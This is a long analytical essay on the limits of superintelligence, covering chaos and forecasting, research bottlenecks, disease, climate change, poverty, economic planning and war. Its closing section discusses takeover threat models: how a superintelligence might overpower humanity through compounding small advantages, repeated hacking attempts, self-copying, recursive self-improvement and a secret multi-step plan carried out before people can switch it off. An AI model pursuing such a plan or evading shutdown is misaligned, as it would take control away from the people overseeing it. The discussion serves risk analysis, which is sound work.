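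Pinball is the standard example in this dispute. In a simple version, three round bumpers with a radius of 2 cm sit 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless board. A ball that is slightly off course hits the curved bumper at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles the difference in angle, and the ball drifts further off course as it crosses the next 5 cm. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2 × 5/2 = 5. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, when nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next bumper. With a launcher accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, prediction would fail after about six bounces, so making the launcher 10,000 times more precise would only double the number of bounces that could be predicted.

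The calculation is sound, but critics deny that it limits anyone's skill at pinball. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They rarely need to know where it would go after 12 free bounces. Defenders of the argument reply that this supports their case, because the players are avoiding the chaotic part of the board. The players do avoid it, but this doesn't limit their score, since a player who keeps regaining control of the ball can go on scoring.

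A player who can act more often needs even less foresight. Suppose a machine could nudge the ball after every bounce and bring it within 0.1 mm of the intended path. The next bounce would increase that error to about 0.5 mm, and the next nudge would reduce it to 0.1 mm again. The ball would stay within about half a millimetre of its path as long as the machine kept working. Physicists use similar fast feedback to hold unstable plasma in fusion experiments.

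To control a system, though, a controller must keep measuring it and have some way to push it. If the controller loses contact with the system, the errors start growing again. Nobody can yet control the weather this way.

People can also prepare for weather they can't forecast exactly. Forecasters typically run about 50 simulations from slightly different starting states and see how many produce, say, a flood. According to Palmer, relief agencies used to wait for the disaster, but now they send food, medicine and shelter if the probability of an extreme event rises above a threshold set in advance.

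Statistics may also remain predictable when individual events aren't. No one can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but past records give a fair estimate of the chance. Heninger and Johnson accept this and think a superintelligence could predict such statistics better than we can. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, or depend on how the system started.

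In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala agrees with Yudkowsky that there is a limit to how accurately events can be predicted, but sees no reason to assume that humans are near it. His best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament on world events. Its most accurate participants, called superforecasters, did better at predicting events 300 days ahead than the other participants did at 100 days. Most participants were therefore well below the limit, but the result doesn't show how close the superforecasters were to it.

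### Predicting people's lives

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, while people who predict what other people will do often wait years or never find out. Sotala reports a psychologist's list of professions in which experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, and parole officers, court judges and stock brokers perform badly. A lack of quick, clear feedback seems to explain much of the difference. If so, the poor record of human experts at predicting people is weak evidence that people are unpredictable.

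The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether modern statistics could do better. Matthew Salganik and more than a hundred co-authors published the results in 2020. The challenge used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth around 2000. Contestants received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected between the child's birth and age 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or joined a training programme. The organisers revealed the outcomes for half the families and used others to score the predictions.

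A total of 160 teams submitted predictions, many made with complex machine-learning methods. The best predictions explained about 20 per cent of the variation in hardship and grades, but only about 5 per cent for each of the other four outcomes. Suppose that grades typically differ from the average by 0.70 points. Guessing the average for every child would then give a typical error of 0.70 points, and explaining 20 per cent of the variation would reduce that error to 0.70 × √0.8, or about 0.63.

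The organisers also tried a simple model that used only four pieces of information: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best of the 160 entries were only slightly better than this model.

The results suggest that weak methods were not the main reason for this, because the teams used very different techniques and still tended to go wrong about the same families. A cleverer technique might have found a pattern that all of them missed. But with about 2,000 families to learn from and about 12,000 pieces of information on each, even a perfect analyst would struggle to tell a complicated pattern from a coincidence.

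Missing information is a more likely explanation. The surveys recorded nothing that happened after age 9, such as a death in the family or a move to a better school. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families at length and concluded in 2024 that unmeasured influences and later events make such outcomes hard to predict, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

The challenge therefore suggests that nobody could make very accurate predictions from these surveys alone. Someone who also had the children's school records up to the age of 14 could surely predict their grades much better. Nobody knows how accurate predictions could become with complete information about a family, because nobody has collected such data.

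### AI forecasters against people

Questions about world events are a better test of reasoning, because the forecaster can look for more information. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple software. This reflects their wider view that people already do many tasks nearly as well as chance allows.

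Tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 in its continuing ForecastBench comparison and the best language model scored 0.101. It extended the trend and estimated that AI would catch up around November 2026, but possibly as early as December 2025 or as late as January 2028.

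AI systems have also improved quickly in the seasonal forecasting cups run by the website Metaculus. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants. By late 2026, an AI system had won a cup for the first time.

One win is limited evidence because a cup has only a few dozen questions, so luck matters. If 500 equally skilled forecasters entered and ten were AI systems, an AI would win about one cup in 50. The win and the earlier high placing together make it unlikely that AI is still much worse than good human forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about trained people in teams, and combined human forecasts usually beat nearly all the individuals who contribute to them. An AI would need to beat such teams clearly, over many questions, to refute the claim.

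Even a clear tie wouldn't prove that both sides were forecasting as well as possible. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance to each of 100 events, and 80 of them happen. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.16. A second forecaster with better sources might know which 80 would happen and score close to 0, so the 0.16 depends on what the first forecaster knew as well as on the events.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts could improve. Sotala cites research suggesting that people can usually track only about three causes when they imagine how a situation will develop, whereas computer models can handle thousands. He also notes that superforecasters lost accuracy when their probabilities were rounded to the nearest 5 per cent, so even fine distinctions carried information. Still, considering more causes helps only if someone can measure them, and a scandal that nobody has uncovered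 yet may decide an election.

An AI system that matched superforecasters would still be useful, because there are few superforecasters and most companies and ministries make decisions without consulting any. A cheap system could make a forecast for each of those decisions. The average forecast would then be much more accurate, even though the best forecasts would be no better than they are now.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

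A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but investors and voters react to predictions about themselves. Suppose a share costs £100 and a trusted forecaster announces that it will cost £120 next week. Buyers will bid the price up to nearly £120 today, so the predicted rise won't happen next week. Once everyone has the same forecast, prices move mainly in response to news that the forecast didn't include.

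A superintelligence could keep its forecast secret and buy the shares itself. But large purchases push up the price, so the more it bought, the less it would gain from each share. Trading on forecasts can't make markets completely unpredictable, though, because some profit must remain for those who find information first. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so people would stop.

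Elections are a little easier, because a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Suppose a party would win 55 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses a quarter of a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50, because its supporters become complacent. A forecast of 55 would be wrong, because the party would get 53.75, but a forecast of 54 would reduce its vote by one point and be correct. In 1954 Herbert Simon proved that such a self-consistent forecast always exists if the vote responds smoothly to what the forecaster publishes. But to find it, the forecaster must know how voters will react, which may be harder to learn than how they intend to vote.

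When people react to a forecast all at once, several different forecasts may come true, or none. A bank can fail because depositors believe a prediction that it will and withdraw their money, or survive because they believe that it is safe and leave their money there. With traffic, if all drivers avoid a road that is forecast to be jammed and take it when it is forecast to be clear, neither forecast can come true. The drivers behave like the program in Turing's proof that does the opposite of whatever another program predicts, and no amount of intelligence would let a forecaster publish the right answer. The forecaster could, however, direct half of the drivers to another road.

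## Which limits bind on disease, climate change, poverty and war?

If a superintelligence designed a drug in an afternoon, patients would still have to try it, and if it drafted a treaty, governments would still have to sign it. The benefit of greater intelligence depends on which such bottlenecks a problem has and whether intelligence can overcome them.

### Amodei's five limiting factors

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

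- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than we can.
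- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work.
- The laws of physics forbid some things outright.

Amodei regards only physical laws as absolute, and gives examples of ways round the other limits. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, physicists might build a bigger accelerator, and a country might adopt a simpler system of clinical trials. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and asks how anyone could be confident that a given bottleneck has no way round it. The question is fair for any single bottleneck, but a project has to wait for whichever one remains, so an optimist needs a way round nearly all of them.

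If a ten-year project is half thinking and half experiments, thinking ten times as fast cuts the total to five and a half years, and even unlimited speed would save only another six months. Faster thinking alone could cut the project to one year only if thinking took up at least nine of the original ten years.

This calculation assumes that the experiments stay the same. If a better thinker needed only half as many, the project would take two and a half years. If it could also run them all at once, it might take a few months.

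### Models in which the returns to intelligence level off

Economists have built more realistic versions of this calculation. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into physical work, *P*, and intelligence work, *I*, which people or machines can do remotely. Total output is

*Y* = [τ*P*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight of physical work, and ρ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, so neither can fully replace the other. As *I* grows without limit, *I*^ρ then shrinks to zero and output approaches τ^(1/ρ)*P*, so more intelligence eventually adds almost nothing.

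With their main values, ρ = −0.67 and τ = 0.2, an economy that starts with one unit of each kind of work could increase its output at most about elevenfold through intelligence alone. With τ = 0.5, the limit is less than threefold. If ρ is 0.25, the two kinds of work are substitutes and there is no limit. With τ = 0.2, a millionfold increase in intelligence then raises output about 400,000-fold.

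The conclusion that returns level off therefore depends on a negative ρ and a fixed amount of physical work. Nobody has measured ρ for these two kinds of work, so Kording and Marinescu used a figure for how easily machines replace workers in American manufacturing. They chose τ to illustrate one possible path of wages. Their model is a good explanation of why returns might level off, but we can't use it to predict at what level.

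The other assumption, that physical work stays fixed, is also open to doubt. Kording's *Intelligence saturation* compares the economy to a baseball player who would still miss some balls with an infinitely clever brain, because his arm moves only so fast. One reader replied that a lack of intelligence may be the main limit on robots, in which case better AI would also increase physical work. In the model, doubling *P* doubles the limit on output.

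Kording and Marinescu point out that robots have become cheaper much more slowly than AI. An industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, halving in price roughly every 13 years. The price of a given AI task currently halves about every six months. But people designed and ran the factories that made those robots, and the trend might change if AI did both. Even then, the limit would rise only as fast as somebody could build factories, mines and power stations.

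In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much AI could speed up research. He treats a research project as many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and averages their speeds, giving the most weight to the slowest. In his main example, the tasks are in effect done one after another. Equipment, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending. If they all became infinitely productive, the project would take a third less time, making it 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also spend the money it saved on the remaining tasks, which would speed them up by another factor of 1.5, so research would go 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

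AI could bring larger gains by taking over tasks from human researchers. The table gives the greatest possible speedup if AI is infinitely good at everything it does. In the middle column, all the equipment becomes infinitely productive too. In the last column only half of it does, because AI can't replace a telescope or a particle accelerator. (Jones gives four of these figures, and the others follow from his formula.)

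| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | All equipment improves | Half of it improves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |

The number of tasks AI can do matters most in this model, and being brilliant at a few of them helps much less. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modest gains in drug development.

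Jones's results depend on how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest. The best estimate of this comes from a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study was about how the abilities of people in a team combine, and AI may combine with people differently. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

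He adds that bottlenecks can occur within each field of research and again when the results of many fields combine. Health is a good example, because people depend on all their organs. Demographers estimate that eliminating every cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in America, since most of the people saved would later die of something else.

### Disease

For many diseases, the main obstacle is still that nobody knows what to change in the body. The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, for example, removes much of the amyloid protein that builds up in patients' brains, but in its main trial it slowed their decline by only 27 per cent over 18 months. Amyloid is evidently at most part of the cause. Amodei thinks that better measuring tools would probably reveal the cause and that prevention might then be fairly simple. If he is right, missing data is currently the main limit on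 solving Alzheimer's, and a superintelligence would help most by inventing ways to collect it.

Drug failure rates also reflect ignorance of mechanisms. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, studied drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. Phase 1 trials mainly test a drug's safety, phase 2 trials test for signs that it works, and phase 3 trials test it on many more patients.

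| Stage | Share that succeed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | 58% | 3.3 years |
| Regulator's review | 91% | 1.3 years |

About 8 per cent of drugs that enter trials reach patients, after ten and a half years on average. Phase 2 has the highest failure rate, and the drugs that fail there have often done what their designers intended without making patients better.

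A superintelligence that always picked the right drug would get about 13 times as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates. But if the trials stayed the same, the first would still take about ten years.

In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 drugs discovered with AI had succeeded in phase 1 trials, but only 4 of 10 had succeeded in phase 2. Even if AI made no difference in phase 2, a result at least that good would occur by chance about a third of the time. This early evidence suggests that AI is good at designing safe molecules, but does not yet show that it is better at predicting which ones will cure people.

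Three results from 2025 fit this pattern. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in the body and design a drug, rentosertib, for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. Insilico took about 18 months to choose the target and the molecule, then more than three years to get the first results from patients.

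The American company Recursion was less successful with REC-994, an existing compound that its AI system had selected, using images of cells, as a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Early results from a phase 2 trial looked hopeful, but the company dropped the drug in May 2025 when longer treatment did not confirm them.

The most advanced of the three is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists designed with the help of physical simulation and machine learning. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported that the drug had met its main goals in phase 3 trials. Doctors already knew that blocking the protein it targets helps, because in 2022 regulators had approved another drug that blocks it. Computation helped find a better molecule for a mechanism already understood.

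Amodei makes a good case against pessimism about clinical trials, arguing that much of their slowness comes from drugs that barely work and so need very large trials. A trial of a drug that cut deaths from 10 per cent to 8 per cent would need about 3,200 patients in each arm, but only about 100 if the drug cut them to 1 per cent. Regulators can also move quickly when the benefit is obvious, as they did with the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19.

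A more effective drug can be tested on fewer patients, but not always in less time. Testing whether a pill taken at 50 prevents dementia at 75 takes 25 years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome. Amodei accepts this for ageing. He says that researchers might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years his forecast covers without yet knowing that they had. He doubts that biologists could make a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, because much of the work can run in parallel.

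His timetable seems possible for diseases with fast, clear outcomes, such as most infections, once researchers know the mechanism. It is much less plausible for slow diseases unless someone finds those early signs.

### Climate change

Working out how to stop global warming does not require a superintelligence. The world emits about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels and has to bring that close to zero. Better climate models would help people prepare for floods and droughts, but they would hardly change the need to cut emissions.

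The International Energy Agency estimated in 2021 that nearly half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would come from technologies not yet on the market. By 2023 it had lowered the figure to about 35 per cent. On the later estimate, roughly a third of the cuts depend at least partly on invention, and the rest depend on building things that people already know how to make.

Removing carbon dioxide from the air could take far less energy than it does now. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum of about 0.12 megawatt-hours per tonne, and today's designs use roughly 20 times as much. Removing a year's emissions with them would take about three times as much energy as all the world's power stations generate in a year. At the theoretical minimum, it would take about 15 per cent of what they generate. No real plant will reach the minimum, but a reasoner that got within a factor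 of four of it would cut the energy needed to about a fifth of what today's designs use.

Even the best design takes time to build. The world has about 1.5 billion motor vehicles and makes about 90 million a year. If every new one were electric, replacing the existing ones at that rate would still take about 17 years. Getting permission can take longer than construction. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, American power projects completed in 2023 typically took about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting up, compared with less than two years in the early 2000s. AI could shorten the engineering studies that cause part of this delay, but not disputes with landowners over power line routes.

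Agreeing to cut emissions is hard because each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefits with everyone. Suppose each of ten similar countries can make a cut that costs it £3 billion and saves all ten £1 billion each in damage. A country that cuts alone loses £2 billion, but if all ten cut, each gains £7 billion. Every government may fully understand this and still prefer to let the others pay.

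Invention can make agreement less necessary. If a new technology reduced the cost of the cut from £3 billion to £0.9 billion, each country would make it for its own benefit. Something like this has happened with solar panels. Their price fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, and many countries now install them simply because they are cheap. Amodei expects AI to have the same effect more widely, by making action so much cheaper that many objections to it disappear.

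That is the most plausible way for a superintelligence to help with climate change. It would work best for electricity and cars, where the clean product can be cheaper than the dirty one. It would work less well for removing carbon dioxide from the air, which costs money however good the machines are and earns nothing unless somebody pays for it.

### Poverty

Some of the worst effects of poverty already have cheap remedies, and the limit on using them seems to be money more than intelligence. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that malaria killed about 597,000 people in 2023, most of them young children in Africa. An insecticide-treated bed net costs around $5, and GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best programmes against malaria save a life for roughly $5,000. Governments and donors spent about $4 billion fighting malaria that year, less than half of the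 $8.3 billion the WHO said was needed.

But a cleverer remedy could achieve more with the existing money. The current malaria vaccines take several doses, which is difficult for people who live a day's walk from the nearest clinic, and Amodei points out that a single-dose vaccine would be much easier to distribute. Scientists might even wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the disease by releasing some with an altered gene that spreads through the population. That would take a few centrally organised releases instead of a campaign to reach millions of people, although neighbouring countries would have to consent because mosquitoes cross borders.

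Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because growth depends more on people and institutions. Corruption and poverty, for example, reinforce each other. But several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year for decades after their governments made a few good decisions, such as encouraging exports. He hopes that AI advisers could help other countries match this and that new technology could add another 10 per cent a year. In what he calls a dream scenario, sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present income per person in five to ten years. Even if the population did not grow, 20 per cent annual growth would raise income per person from his figure of about $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's level would take the full ten years.

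Good economic advice helps only if the government wants to follow it. A minister who profits from an import monopoly keeps it for the money, not because he misunderstands economics.

### Could a planner replace markets?

To run a whole economy better than markets do, a superintelligence would need data about what everyone has, wants and can make. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the classic argument against central planning, Hayek (1945) pointed out that nobody ever has those data in one place. They consist of millions of pieces of local knowledge, such as which machine is idle this week or which supplier is unreliable.

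Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, even if they don't know why it became scarce.

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, treats economic planning as a problem in linear programming, the method that gives lower bounds on delivery routes. The planner must decide how much of each good to make from limited supplies of labour, materials and machines. The best general methods are guaranteed to solve such a problem within a number of steps that grows roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities to decide.

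The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a desktop computer could solve a planning problem of that size in one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to somebody in Smolensk, so the plan must treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 places, there are 1,000 times as many goods and the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly 1,000 years. Accepting a slightly worse plan hardly shortens the calculation, because the time depends only weakly on the precision.

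Computing a plan of this kind no longer looks hopeless. The largest supercomputers are about ten million times as fast as a desktop of 2012, which would reduce 1,000 years to about an hour if all their processors could share the work perfectly. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, doubted that they could, because nearly everything in an economy depends on everything else. Researchers have since developed methods that are easier to share among processors, and these have handled some very large problems.

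*The Political Economy of Complexity* (2022) makes the stronger claim that socialist planning is non-computable, so no machine could do it, however fast. Shalizi disagrees, and he seems right for a plan with a fixed list of goods and techniques. He says the difficulties are about scale, and linear programming always reaches an answer eventually.

But real economies don't fit linear programming very well. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much with one passenger as with a hundred, and an airline can't run a fraction of a flight. Planning with such all-or-nothing choices is NP-hard in general. As with delivery routes, a planner might still find very good answers in practice. Markets don't guarantee the best answer to these problems either.

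The planner's other difficulties don't depend on computing power. To get easier targets, factory managers may lie about what they can produce. A superintelligence could catch some lies by checking electricity bills and deliveries, but it would learn much less about what a manager could do with more effort. The planner must also weigh millions of goods against each other, such as towels against nappies, and people disagree about how much each is worth. Even if everyone voted on the outline of a plan, somebody would still have to fill in the details, and each detail favours some people over others.

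Markets settle these disagreements according to how much people spend. That isn't neutral either, because a family too poor to buy a bed net has no effect on the demand for nets.

Planning works on a smaller scale. Large companies plan their own operations, with profit as an agreed aim, and central banks set some interest rates. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested to Amodei that firms such as Walmart and Uber may now know enough about their customers to weaken Hayek's argument. Amodei is still somewhat sceptical that AI could plan a whole economy, and doubts that governments should let it. A superintelligence could plausibly handle the arithmetic, so the strongest reasons for doubt are now about information and values.

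### War

Wars are expensive for both sides, yet governments sometimes fight instead of agreeing on the likely result and saving the cost. Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each. A would win a war with a probability of 60 per cent, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves B with more than 30, so both do better than by fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out the main reasons why governments may fail to agree on such a division.

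If both sides are too confident, there may be no deal that both would accept. If A believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it will refuse anything below 70. If B believes its own chance is 60 per cent, it will insist on at least 50, which leaves at most 50 for A.

A superintelligence could help by estimating each side's odds of winning a war more accurately, but no analysis of public information could fully make up for what only the governments know. Each government knows things about its own weapons and determination that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate. A government may also be unable to prove its strength without losing some of it, because a secret weapon often stops working once the enemy knows about it.

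Other wars could start even if both sides knew all the facts. Suppose A is growing stronger and next year will have an 80 per cent chance of winning. B can expect 30 from fighting now, but next year it could expect only 20 − 10 = 10, so A could then demand up to 90. A may promise not to do so, but nobody can enforce the promise, so B may attack while its chances are better. A better forecast would only make B more certain that its position was about to worsen. Bostrom's "singleton", a single world authority, would solve this problem by enforcing promises, but it would need power over both countries as well as intelligence.

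Sometimes the two sides have incompatible aims. Two religious movements may each want sole control of the same holy city, or one government may want another to cease to exist. There may then be no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, in which case even a clever mediator could not find one.

Amodei is much less hopeful about peace than about health. He sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently favour peace or democracy, because it can help both sides of a conflict. He proposes that democracies work together to gain a lead in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that join them. But countries outside the coalition would then be in B's position, watching a rival become stronger, so they would need to be able to trust the offer.

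### Better persuasion, bargaining and institutions

The obvious objection is that people can build consent, agreement and trust by talking, and a superintelligence might be far better at that than any diplomat. It might also design institutions that nobody has thought of.

There is some evidence that AI can help people agree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments in which small groups in Britain discussed divisive political questions. An AI system wrote statements intended to win the whole group's support. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the participants had little to lose and no reason to lie about their views, unlike governments negotiating over territory.

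In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on bargaining. If a buyer and a seller each know only what an object is worth to themselves, then in general no set of rules can ensure that they trade whenever both could gain, unless somebody subsidises the deal or forces them to take part.

For example, suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be £16.67. Under the best possible rules it is £14.06, or 84 per cent of that. People can already achieve this with a simple procedure in which each side writes down a price and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A superintelligence could not design rules that do better on this problem.

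Like Shannon's limit, this ceiling rises if the problem changes. A mediator who could check what the object was worth to each side could do better than 84 per cent. Inspections serve this purpose in disputes between countries. The New START treaty, for example, allowed America and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. AI could probably make such checks cheaper and harder to cheat, perhaps by confirming that a site contains no forbidden weapons without revealing anything else about it. Better verification seems the most promising contribution a superintelligence could make to peace. Both governments would still have to let the inspectors in, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

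Economists have already designed institutions that might limit climate change. In 2015 William Nordhaus proposed that countries which cut their emissions should form a club and put a tariff on goods from those that don't. In the example of the ten countries, any penalty above £2 billion would make cutting worthwhile. No large group of countries has formed such a club in full, which suggests that good designs are easier to find than governments willing to adopt them. A superintelligence might find a design that more governments would accept, but nobody knows how much better it could be than Nordhaus's.

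No comparable theorem limits persuasion, and AI may well become much better at it than people. Better persuasion would probably help most where people misunderstand their own interests, as when parents refuse a safe vaccine. Where aims really conflict, each side can have its own persuader. Amodei imagines giving every dissident an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Serbia's ruler Slobodan Milošević in 2000, but he also expects AI to give dictators better propaganda and surveillance. If a superintelligence ended a conflict by changing what people want, many of them would not regard that as a solution.

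The table shows how much each limit matters for the four problems.

| Problem | Room for better ideas | Missing information | Computation and chaos | Bottlenecks besides thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Large | Binds first, because the causes of many diseases are unknown | Make the effects of drugs hard to calculate, though experiments can often replace the calculation | The length of trials, especially for slow diseases |
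| Climate change | Large for removing carbon dioxide, smaller for electricity | Seldom binds | Limit detailed forecasts, but not the choice of remedy | Bind most: construction, permission and agreement between countries |
| Poverty | Moderate, mainly in cheaper remedies | Binds on anyone who tries to plan a whole economy | A weaker obstacle to planning than in 2012 | Bind most: money, and governments willing to act |
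| War | Unknown, but probably large for verification | Binds when governments hide their strength | Limit forecasts of how a crisis will develop | Bind most: promises that nobody can enforce, and conflicting aims |

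## Do these limits make superintelligence less dangerous?

The limits on intelligence are less reassuring than some people think, because to overpower humanity a superintelligence would only have to do better than its opponents, not meet a fixed standard. It might manage that even if it could not forecast next month's weather, foresee what a drug will do to patients or solve every NP-hard problem. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player even though nobody knows how to play chess perfectly.

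In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues that if P ≠ NP, the limit applies to humans and robots alike. Robots trying to defeat humanity would "merely need to be smarter than us", with rules of thumb that are imperfect but better than the ones evolution gave people. They would not have to solve every problem in NP quickly.

A ceiling on performance protects people only in contests where they already play close to it, as in tic-tac-toe. In Go, even the best professionals turned out to be well below it. Such ceilings should reassure us only if we know that conflicts between people and machines are more like tic-tac-toe than Go.

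Some bottlenecks that slow useful projects would not slow an attack. A poisoner does not need the patient consent or the roughly ten years of trials that a drug company needs. Other bottlenecks would also hold back a hostile superintelligence. It would run on chips and electricity that people produce, so it would need either human help or a great many robots to keep going.

### Small advantages

The argument from complexity that Gwern reconstructs also assumes that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards, and that these small gains make little difference in the long run.

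Gwern replies that small advantages often bring large rewards when agents compete. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second. Shipping companies have profit margins of only a few per cent. If better planning cuts costs by 1 per cent at a company with annual revenue of £100 million and costs of £97 million, its profit rises by about a third. Small gains also accumulate. An investor who earns 7 per cent a year instead of 6 has 60 per cent more money after fifty years.

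Gwern's main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, reached a peak rating of about 2882, and the best program of 2016 had a rating of 3358. The rating system predicts the program's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

1/(1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

If we treat 0.94 as the program's chance of winning each game, Carlsen wins about one best-of-five match in 500. Both figures are rough, because programs and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents, and because strong players often draw. But draws would not help Carlsen much, because a program that won 88 per cent of its games and drew the rest would also average 0.94, and he would never win a match.

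The table shows how repetition magnifies smaller advantages, if each round is independent of the others.

| Chance of winning one round | Best of 5 | Best of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% |

Few real conflicts are this simple. Share trading is one of the closest, because traders make thousands of similar bets and soon learn the results. Hacking favours repeated attempts even more, because an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, unless the defenders notice the failures and fix the weakness.

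A secret plan that fails if any step is noticed becomes riskier with each added step. If it has 20 steps and each has a 95 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan has only a 36 per cent chance of staying secret. A superintelligence trying to take power might face many such steps, especially early on, when people could still switch it off.

Chess is also a closed game, in which both players start with the same pieces and neither can bring in more or change the rules. A grandmaster with plenty of time should beat the best program if the program starts without its queen. Humanity would begin a conflict with nearly all the factories, power stations and weapons, so a superintelligence would need a large advantage in skill, or a way to acquire such resources before the conflict began.

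An AI system could, however, copy itself. Gwern points out that a society has to pick from millions of children and train the best for 15 years or more to produce one world-class Go player, but anyone with the hardware can copy a program. Even if each copy were no better than a capable person, millions of them could change the world a great deal. The argument from complexity assumes that if each AI system makes only a small difference, all of them together also make only a small difference.

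### Does hardness slow self-improvement?

A small lead could become a large one if AI systems designed better AI systems, which then designed even better ones. Ramez Naam argued against this in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. Hertling (2014) called the posts excellent but disputed them in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*. Naam told Gizmodo, in *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, that machines smarter than people are possible in principle but much harder to build than enthusiasts believe.

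Naam's calculation assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. Suppose a human team has an intelligence of 1 and an AI system has an intelligence of 2. If the AI can manage a design with a difficulty of 2, it can build a mind with an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41, which is roughly 71 per cent of its own. Naam concluded that such an AI would not have reached "escape velocity".

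This calculation must be wrong, because by the same rule a team of level 1 could design only a mind of level 1, so nobody could have built the AI of level 2. Gwern adds that the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor.

Naam's second post starts from a more sensible assumption, that an agent of level 1 can build one of level 2. Since that design has a difficulty of 4, an AI of level 2 should manage a difficulty of 8 with the same time and equipment. It can therefore build a mind of level √8, or 2.83. The next two minds have levels of 3.36 and 3.67, and later levels approach 4 without passing it. Naam drew the same general conclusion from a reader's spreadsheet, that progress levels off whenever difficulty grows faster than intelligence.

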